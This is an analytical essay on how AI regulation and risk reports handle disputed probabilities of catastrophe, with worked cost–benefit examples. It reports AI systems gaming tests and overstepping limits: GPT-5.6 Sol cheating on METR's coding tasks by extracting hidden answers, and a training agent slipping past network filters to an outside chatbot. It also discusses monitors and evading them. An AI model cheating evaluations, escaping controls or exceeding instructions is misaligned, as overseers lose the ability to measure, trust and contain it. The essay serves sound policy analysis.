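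Many of the experts also work for the companies that create the hazard. SMARTmania describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10%, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong urged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. A chemical company's toxicologist has an obvious reason to call the product safe, but the direction of an AI researcher's bias is harder to predict. A developer may want to avoid regulation, or may gain from talk of how powerful its product is, and a safety researcher's job depends on others taking the danger seriously.

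### Are the probabilities usable?

Some people who put a number on the risk of AI catastrophe also doubt that anyone can estimate it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

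The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should therefore ignore such numbers. They argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways:

- Counting similar events in the past, as a car insurer does. Nothing sufficiently like an AI takeover has ever happened.
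- Deriving it from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and know from nuclear tests roughly how much energy would darken the sky. There is no comparable theory for AI.
- Pointing to a good record on other forecasts. But someone can be excellent at everyday questions and still overestimate rare disasters a thousandfold.

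Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect overestimates of small risks. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the events they forecast range from very unlikely to very likely, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, using a common scoring rule, that the first forecaster is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

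The thought experiment proves less than claimed. It needs so many forecasts because few of its questions concern rare events. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated rare events, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Enough suitable questions can therefore reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates. But nobody can show that skill on those questions carries over to AI, which is again the first problem on the list.

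Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, but in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both groups' forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters' was further off. This is only one question, and it concerns AI's ability, not the risk of extinction.

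A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is itself a judgment about the risk. In reply to the related point that forecasts may also be too low, they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is one defensible choice about which mistake is worse. For some hazards, Congress has instead put the burden on the other side by requiring reasonable certainty of no harm.

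Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting would not fix. To decide whether to prevent something, an official has to know what would happen without prevention. That is easy to define for an asteroid. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what "no prevention" would mean for AI. A low estimate of the risk may just reflect confidence that people will take precautions, in which case it is no argument against taking them.

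The critics are right that 10% is not a measurement, and that officials may read almost anything into it. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. But the numbers help show where people disagree. If the 22 participants had only called the risk "high" or "low", nobody would have learned that they agreed about the arrival of powerful AI and disagreed about what would follow.

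An official may not need an exact figure either. A doctoral researcher on AI risk, commenting on Marcus's newsletter, suggests first working out the probability at which a particular decision would change. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 1 in 10,000, the median sceptic and the median concerned participant should both support it, while the sceptic who put the risk at 1 in 1,000,000 should not.

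## How AI rules and risk reports handle uncertainty

Lawmakers and AI developers have had to choose procedures for dealing with catastrophic risk while experts disagree about its probability. Three questions drawn from the Academies' advice can help judge these procedures: do they require decision-makers to compare options, to separate the kinds of uncertainty, and to explain how uncertainty affected the decision?

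### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers risks from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to manage these risks under the Act.

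A company that signs the Code has to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and go ahead with the model only if it is. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a word. One of the Code's examples combines the probability "unlikely" with the impact "high". The Code does not attach percentages to such words, so officials may not be able to tell whether the company means 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Allowing words is understandable, since a company with no data on catastrophes would have to invent a precise figure. But the Code also allows a range of percentages, which would give officials more information without implying precision.

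The main provision on uncertainty is a safety margin. Companies define tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and have to leave a margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for three things:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have failed to bring out everything it can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past
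- someone may get around the safeguards

Suppose a company sets a tier at solving 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, and its new model solves 45%. A margin of 10 percentage points would leave the model below the tier, but a margin of 20 would require the company to treat it as having reached the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size, so two AI companies with identical test results could use different margins and reach opposite conclusions. EPA's factors of ten are crude, but they are the same for every manufacturer.

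The three items in the margin separate uncertainties by where they arise. This is useful, but it doesn't show officials which uncertainties the company could reduce with another month of testing and which will remain regardless. The Code comes closer to making that distinction in its rules on forecasting. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

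The Code has companies estimate a model's risk before considering ways to reduce it, an order that the National Research Council's 2009 committee wanted to reverse. A company considers remedies such as restricting access or withholding the model if the estimated risk is unacceptable. It must also compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. This comparison can show how much the safeguards reduce the risk together, but not whether a cheaper or stronger set would be better.

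The Code does best on the third question. Before releasing a model, a company has to send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision, describes the safety margins and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Officials in the 1976 swine flu programme had no such list of facts that would change their decision. But the public may learn much less than the AI Office, because the company has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

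### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI models that share much of their wording. They apply mainly to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

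California's SB 53 requires these companies to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law does not require them to state how uncertain any of these assessments are, whereas the federal Safe Drinking Water Act does require this of EPA.

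New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it requires a company's framework to describe its approach "in detail". The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also lets an office in the Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements by regulation. New York could therefore require companies to report bounds or rival estimates without passing another law.

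Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also notes, not whether its estimate of the risk is right. Under the Senate's version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the rules. If a company promised in its framework to analyse uncertainty, an auditor could therefore find that it had not done so. But a company that made no such promise could pass the audit with a single unexplained figure for the risk.

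| Rules | Must developers compare options? | Must they separate kinds of uncertainty? | Must they explain the effect on the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Only the risk with safeguards against the risk from the model's full abilities | Partly, by where the uncertainty arises | Yes, mainly to the AI Office |
| California | No | No | They describe their general procedure for reviewing assessments before release |
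| New York | No | No, though regulators could add reporting requirements | As in California, but in detail |
| Illinois | No | No | As in California, with an audit of compliance |

Companies have wide discretion over which risks count as "foreseeable and material", because none of the three laws sets a minimum probability for a material risk. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of a model at 1 in 1,000,000 may see nothing to report, while someone who puts it at 1 in 10 would see an emergency. A legal definition cannot settle that disagreement, but the states could have required companies to give the probability they were using.

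All three states also prohibit companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This could discourage false precision, since a company that claims more certainty than its tests support takes a legal risk. It could also encourage vagueness, because it is easier to show that "0.1%" is wrong than that "low" is.

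By October 2026, only California's requirements were in force. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits in Illinois start in 2028. The federal government may try to block some of these state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that in December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard".

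### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Developers' frameworks deal more directly than the state laws with uncertainty about whether a model has a dangerous ability. If a company cannot rule out the ability, it treats the model as if it had it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do so. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with the biological and chemical risks of its ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's "High" level.

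OpenAI uses such levels to decide which safeguards a model needs. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was treating all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and had adapted its safeguards accordingly. It judged that none reached High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

This rule works much like one of EPA's defaults, although EPA makes the opposite, unstated assumption about untested chemicals. A company that applies the rule honestly therefore gains nothing by leaving a model untested.

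The two also differ in when the assumption applies and what it takes to set it aside. EPA's defaults apply when data on a chemical are missing, and the National Research Council committee wanted the agency to replace them only when an alternative was clearly superior. The AI rule applies once a model is so capable that tests can no longer rule out the danger, and to set it aside a developer needs evidence that the model falls below the threshold.

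How hard it is to escape depends on what "rule out" means. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it lets at least 5% of untrained people complete a harmless stand-in for a step in making a weapon. If the true success rate were 5% and the company tested 20 people, there would be a 36% chance that all of them would fail, so 20 failures do not rule out the danger. With 60 people, that chance drops to about 5%. A company that accepts 20 failures and one that requires 60 could both say they had ruled out the danger.

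Testing more people reduces only parameter uncertainty, which here is uncertainty about the success rate on one task. It doesn't show that the stand-in task resembles the real one, or that determined attackers would do no better than volunteers. Those are model uncertainties, and a company could obscure them by reporting a large number of trials. A published list of the evidence required, like EPA's for kidney tumours in male rats, would make this harder. For an AI model, the list would specify the tasks, the number and skill of the people tested, and the success rate that the results must rule out.

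The rule sets in advance how uncertainty will affect a decision, which the Institute of Medicine committee would probably have welcomed. But a label such as "High" doesn't show how uncertain the developer is. Models with a 5% and a 95% chance of being above the threshold may get the same label and the same safeguards. The label also doesn't show which safeguards the company considered and rejected, or how much legitimate work in biology or computer security its safeguards prevent. The rule helps only with dangers for which a company has set a threshold. For others, the unstated default may again be to assume there is no risk.

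### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside testers had an unusual problem measuring Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. METR, which tested Sol, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

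Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and published results for three ways of scoring the cheating.

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
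|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

How testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers exclude the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If a model cheats mainly on long tasks, for which there are few other results, its time horizon will be very uncertain.

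METR's usual figure has an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which excludes the central estimates from the other two scoring methods. The interval describes only the uncertainty within one method, while the gap between the rows reflects uncertainty about which method is right. If METR had published only the usual figure, readers might have thought its interval covered all the uncertainty. Publishing all three rows is in line with the 2009 committee's advice on rival theories.

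The most relevant row depends partly on the question. An employer who wants working software should count a faked solution as a failure. Someone who wants to know whether a model could get around its developer's controls should look at the cheating itself. Excluding attempts that involved cheating makes sense only if the remaining attempts are a fair sample, and METR found that excluding them left no data for several informative long tasks.

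METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's abilities. But based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It therefore didn't think that Sol could fully automate AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, the level above High.

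METR explains fairly well how uncertainty affected its conclusion, since readers can see that it set its own measurement aside and what it relied on instead. But some of that other evidence came from the company under evaluation, and a long-term trend is a poor guide to whether one particular model has departed from it. METR also didn't say how long a time horizon would have changed its conclusion. If even 270 hours would not have changed it, the dispute over scoring had no bearing on the conclusion, and METR could have said so.

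METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that detects and reports such behaviour would probably notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. These views are consistent, though a critic could object to finding reassurance in bad behaviour and danger in good behaviour. Under Bayes' rule, anyone who is reassured by visible misconduct must be at least a little less reassured by its absence. However, this means that good behaviour in a test cannot show that a model is safe. METR thought that checking whether models had merely become better at evading monitoring would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

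OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said it had understood this as a check for confidential information and had not changed its conclusions because of it. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The EU Code is stricter with companies when outside evaluators test models already on the market, and generally doesn't let a company's disclosure procedure delay publication by more than 30 business days.

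### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence on AI as a whole instead of a single model. More than 100 experts contributed to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt ineffective measures if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The same problem led EPA to ask the Institute of Medicine for advice.

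The report describes experts' disagreement about loss of control in words and does not combine their views into a probability. David Keith's argument against pooling expert judgments supports this choice, but Keith also wanted analysts to work out what each judgment would imply for a decision. The report's purpose is to summarize the science without recommending particular policies, so it leaves governments to work out whether the disagreement would change what they should do.

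## Choosing among AI policies when the probabilities are disputed

A government can find out whether experts' disagreement matters to its decision without settling the disagreement first. Following the Academies' advice, it would start by listing its options, including doing nothing. By December 2026, American politicians and AI companies had proposed a wide range of policies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted companies to assess risks before training a model and the government to be able to block models that failed independent tests. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasts his proposals with a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible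 limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

The next step is to classify the uncertainties in each option. The price of an audit is a parameter that a few trials would be enough to estimate. The effect of licensing on the risk is a matter of model uncertainty, because it depends on how a catastrophe would come about. Developers also vary, so a rule that changes a lot at a careless company might change almost nothing at a careful one. The probability of catastrophe is deeply uncertain, so a simple analysis should avoid relying on a single figure for it.

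### How likely does a catastrophe have to be?

Break-even analysis meets that requirement. The analyst calculates how large the risk must be for a policy to be worth its cost, then checks which experts estimate that the risk is above that level.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the method. An AI catastrophe would cost $4,000 trillion, or $500,000 for each of 8 billion people. A government can subject AI companies to mandatory audits, which cost $0.02 trillion and cut the risk of catastrophe by 1%, or to strict licensing, which costs $12 trillion and cuts it by 30%. These cuts are relative, so licensing would reduce a 20% risk to 14%. A sceptical expert puts the risk without either policy at 0.1%, and a worried expert at 20%.

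| Option | Break-even probability | Net gain if the risk is 0.1% | Net gain if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 1 in 2,000 | $0.02 trillion | $7.98 trillion |
| Strict licensing | 1 in 100 | –$10.8 trillion | $228 trillion |

The break-even probability is the policy's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the catastrophe were certain. For licensing, this is $12 trillion divided by 30% of $4,000 trillion.

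Both experts should prefer audits to doing nothing, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 200. They should disagree about licensing. The government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below about 1%, not whether it is 5% or 50%.

Audits leave 99% of the risk in place, so agreement on them doesn't mean they are enough. A politician could easily present them as the consensus policy, even though the worried expert accepts them only as better than nothing.

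### Choosing between the two experts

The Institute of Medicine committee noted that each method of analysis has its own rule for identifying the best option. Under minimax regret, the government compares each option with the one that would be best if a given expert were right.

| Option | Regret if the risk is 0.1% | Regret if the risk is 20% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0.02 trillion | $228 trillion | $228 trillion |
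| Audits | $0 | $220.02 trillion | $220.02 trillion |
| Strict licensing | $10.82 trillion | $0 | $10.82 trillion |

The rule selects licensing, but it would do so even if hardly anyone believed the worried expert. A more informative test is how likely that expert must be to be right for licensing to be the better choice. Licensing has a higher expected gain than audits if the worried expert has at least a 4.7% chance of being right and the sceptic is right otherwise. An official who rejects licensing on these numbers is therefore claiming to be more than 95% sure that the sceptic is right.

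With equal weights on the two experts, learning which of them is right would be worth $5.41 trillion, half the regret from licensing when the risk is low. Real research would be worth much less, because a result would change the decision only if it were about 20 times as likely under the sceptic's view as under the worried expert's. The 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants showed that questions whose answers would do much to settle the matter are hard to find.

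None of the three options is robust. By the sceptic's estimate, licensing costs $12 trillion and provides only $1.2 trillion of safety, while by the worried expert's estimate, audits leave nearly all of the danger in place. Someone using robust decision making would try to design a better option, such as audits now and a licensing law that takes effect after a defined warning. Suppose preparing the law costs $0.1 trillion, a warning always comes if the risk is 20% and never if it is 0.1%, and licensing that starts late cuts the risk by 15% instead of 30%. This option is then the best of the four for an official who gives the worried expert between about a 0.1% and an 8% chance of being right. Above about 8%, it is better to license at once. If the warning never comes, the government has paid for a law it doesn't use and is no safer than with audits alone.

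### How much a policy reduces the risk

So far, the example has treated the effect of licensing as known. Suppose licensing cuts the risk by only 1%, like audits, but still costs $12 trillion. If the risk is 20%, licensing loses $4 trillion, while audits still gain $7.98 trillion. The break-even probability for licensing rises from 1% to 30%, so even the worried expert should oppose it.

A policy's effectiveness can therefore matter as much as the probability of catastrophe, because the benefit depends on the two multiplied together. If the government thinks licensing is equally likely to cut the risk by 30% or by 1%, and still gives the experts equal weight, learning how well licensing works would be worth $5.99 trillion, compared with $5.70 trillion for learning which expert is right.

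Research on effectiveness is also more likely to succeed. A government can plant faults in a company's safeguards and count how many the auditors find, or try licensing on a few developers first. Such tests could at least rule out a scheme that fails on today's systems.

Much of the public argument is about how well safety measures work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk from AI depends on how developers train and test their models and on whether they hold them back, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for what is coming. Two people who assign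 the same probability to catastrophe could therefore disagree about a law requiring every company to follow those practices.

A policy may also work against one kind of catastrophe and not another. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, describes two worst cases (reported in Gilson, 2026). In one, people use AI to make something like a supervirus, and in the other, a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. Checking customers' identities might help prevent the first but would do little to prevent the second, so an analyst should estimate a policy's effect on each separately.

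### Published estimates

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year if the spending removed the whole risk, or 1% if it removed a fifth of the risk.

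Jones's full model allows for this. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even without valuing future generations. The newsletter Klement on Investing reports that the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP when the risk is half as large as in the main case, and 5.9% when the risk is unchanged but spending reduces it by 20% instead of half. In Jones's model, less effective spending therefore matters about as much as a smaller risk. According to DT Next, he wrote that the question at first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics".

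*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a more extreme result. It finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, for ever, to make advanced AI safe, even with probabilities that the paper considers consistent with Yann LeCun's very low estimate. The paper concludes that humanity underinvests colossally in AI safety. But the 10% is the value of a policy that guarantees a good outcome, which no audit, licence or research programme can do, so it doesn't show how much to spend on the available policies.

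An analyst can also solve for a quantity other than the probability. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether another year of science does more good than harm if it also brings dangerous technologies closer. Superforecasters' answers imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 a year once the dangerous period begins, and domain experts' answers imply about 1 in 4,375. The paper calculates how valuable the long-run future would have to be for the danger to cancel the benefits of the science. The answer is about 19,000 to 91,000 years of life at today's population and living standards using the superforecasters' figures, and 95 to 472 years using the experts'. For someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of lasting a few thousand years, the conclusion might therefore depend on which forecasters they trust. Someone who expects millions of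 good years might reach the same conclusion with either group's figures.

The options included in these models also affect their results. In earlier work, Jones asked how much existential risk people should accept in return for AI-driven growth. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension for the effective altruism community, adds the possibility of pausing deployment to work on safety, and of growth from sources other than AI. Allowing for this other growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because society then gives up less by forgoing advanced AI.

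Robust-decision studies of AI policy seem to be rarer than cost–benefit studies. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the method's main texts and a British study that used it to evaluate state support for nuclear power. An energy analyst can use a working model of costs and demand, but there is no accepted model that connects an AI licensing rule to the chance of catastrophe.

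### When the stakes are too large

The $500,000 per person in the invented example is low by American standards. At $10 million a life, a catastrophe would cost $80,000 trillion, and licensing that cuts the risk by 30% would break even at a risk of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 100. The sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 should then support licensing, so the disagreement over it would disappear without any new evidence about AI.

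Large enough stakes can justify almost any precaution. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites a Dutch rule for nuclear plants, which allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. The limit falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. Extended to the whole human population, the rule would allow a yearly risk of less than 1 in 10²², which no test of an AI system could establish.

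Physicists have had a similar argument about a particle collider. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses limits as low as 1 in 10¹⁵ a year on the risk of destroying the world. The paper accepts that some cost–benefit analyses might find such a limit too strict, but argues that they could show only that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

Tiny claimed effects cause as much trouble as tiny probabilities. With a 20% risk and $80,000 trillion at stake, a policy that cut the risk by one part in a million would be worth $16 billion. A policy that raised it by the same amount, perhaps by driving a developer to a country with weaker rules, would do $16 billion of harm. Nobody could measure either effect, or even tell which one a policy has. Officials should be wary of any policy whose benefits depend on multiplying an unmeasurable effect by an enormous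 loss.

A partial remedy is to count only people alive now. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They also argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on the value of all future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices today. Counting only people alive now keeps the stakes finite and familiar, but their size can still determine the result, as the change from $500,000 to $10 million shows.

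### Delay, concentrated power and permanent harm

The example also leaves out two costs that opponents of licensing care about most. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because it would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. If licensing delayed $30 trillion worth of new medicines and other benefits, its break-even probability would rise from 1% to 3.5%, and an expert who put the risk at 2% would no longer prefer it. The worried expert would still prefer licensing to audits unless the delay cost more than $220 trillion.

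Strict licensing might also leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or a government. If an official considers a permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, each percentage point that licensing added to the probability of tyranny would add $40 trillion to the cost of licensing. An increase of 5.7 points would cancel the whole benefit of licensing, even at a 20% risk of catastrophe. The probability of tyranny is at least as uncertain as that of catastrophe, and including only one of them in the analysis largely determines which policy it favors.

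According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Cass Sunstein wants regulators facing catastrophic risks to choose the least costly way of achieving their goal, rather than ask whether the benefits exceed the costs. In the example, audits cost $0.02 trillion for each percent of the risk they remove, and licensing costs $0.4 trillion. Audits are 20 times more cost-effective, but they can't achieve a 30% cut. Someone still has to set the goal, which reopens the argument about the size of the risk.

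The strongest case for acting early concerns steps that can't be reversed, such as publishing a model, rather than AI development as a whole. A licence has no effect on models that people have already downloaded, and a security executive told Infosecurity Magazine, in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, that criminals already use freely available models with their safeguards removed. Irreversibility also seems to favour licensing, because a government can repeal a law but can't undo an extinction. But licensing can do lasting harm too, since people may die waiting for a treatment, and a company that has gained control of a technology may not give it up when the law changes.

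### Who should deliberate

AI companies make many of these choices in private. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

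By the standards of the 1996 National Research Council committee, a decision about catastrophic AI is unique and has wide impact, so it calls for broad participation throughout. Engineers and security specialists should estimate how well each safeguard works, but they have no special authority on how to value a catastrophe, how long patients should wait for new medicines or how much power a licensed company should have. Answering those questions requires people who would bear the consequences, including smaller developers, workers, and people in countries that have no leading AI company but would share the harm from any disaster.

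*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends combining public deliberation with robust methods, using several models instead of one. Lempert thinks this could repair the conversation between experts, officials and the public. The break-even figures would suit such a discussion because participants could question the $4,000 trillion or the 30% without having to agree on a probability.

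Companies would still have an advantage because they hold most of the information about their models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for policy to develop "openly and repeatedly", with rules that grow stronger as capabilities evolve. Repeated review is sensible, but it should also allow for loosening a rule that turns out not to work. Otherwise people who doubt the rule have good reason to oppose its first version.

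### What should reopen a decision

OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 show how a developer reacts to new evidence.

| | Announced on 18 August | Announced on 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What had happened | The July attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the coming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities | An agent in training got around network filters and reached an outside chatbot |
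| What OpenAI stopped | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release, for two weeks | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, for 11 days |
| What it did before resuming | Strengthened isolation and extended monitoring | Had AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found |

A rule set in advance played a part in OpenAI's decision in August to pause some work on its model Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that level for Astra, and it paused whatever work on the model did not meet stricter controls.

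The rules for restarting were vaguer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that its largest planned training run would wait for "more evidence of alignment", without saying what evidence would be enough. In the same post, it said that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule is much better because an outsider could check whether staff had followed it.

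In the post, OpenAI also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays". Figures like these could replace some of the guesses in a cost–benefit analysis of licensing.

News reports differ on what prompted the September pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese news site 千龙网, links it to an escape on 20 September. That date fits the 11 days that The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives for the pause, which ended on 1 October. According to 千龙网, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI decided not to restart the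 affected run, whose rewards had already penalized such escapes. The incident is therefore evidence about how well safeguards work as well as about danger, because it gives some support to monitoring and counts against relying on penalties.

A government could write a list of such observations into its policy from the start. In the invented example, it might include these:

| Observation | What to reconsider |
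|---|---|
| Agents escape again after a developer has fixed the known flaws | Whether to move from audits to licensing |
| Auditors miss most of the faults planted to test them | Whether audits are worth keeping in their present form |
| Licensed developers have as many serious incidents as before | Whether licensing reduces the risk at all |
| Licensing leaves only two or three developers, or holds up important treatments | Whether to narrow or repeal it |

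Suppose an official gives the worried expert a 2% chance of being right and so chooses audits over licensing. An event three times as likely if the expert is right as if the expert is wrong would raise this to about 6%, above the 4.7% at which licensing becomes the better choice. It is hard to say whether the Hugging Face attack was such an event. People who fear a loss of control had predicted something like it, but a sceptic could also have expected capable agents to exploit badly secured systems. This ambiguity gives officials a reason to settle the list beforehand.

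They should also set review dates that don't depend on an incident, since a catastrophe might come without a smaller one first. Anthropic did something close to this when it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the decision. The company said it would extend the delay if progress was too slow, though Anthropic itself judges that progress.

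A company can also change its own triggers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August. It had good reason to, because the attack had exposed dangers in testing, before any release. But a company free to tighten its rules could also relax them later, and a security consultant quoted by Infosecurity Magazine argued that the AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves.

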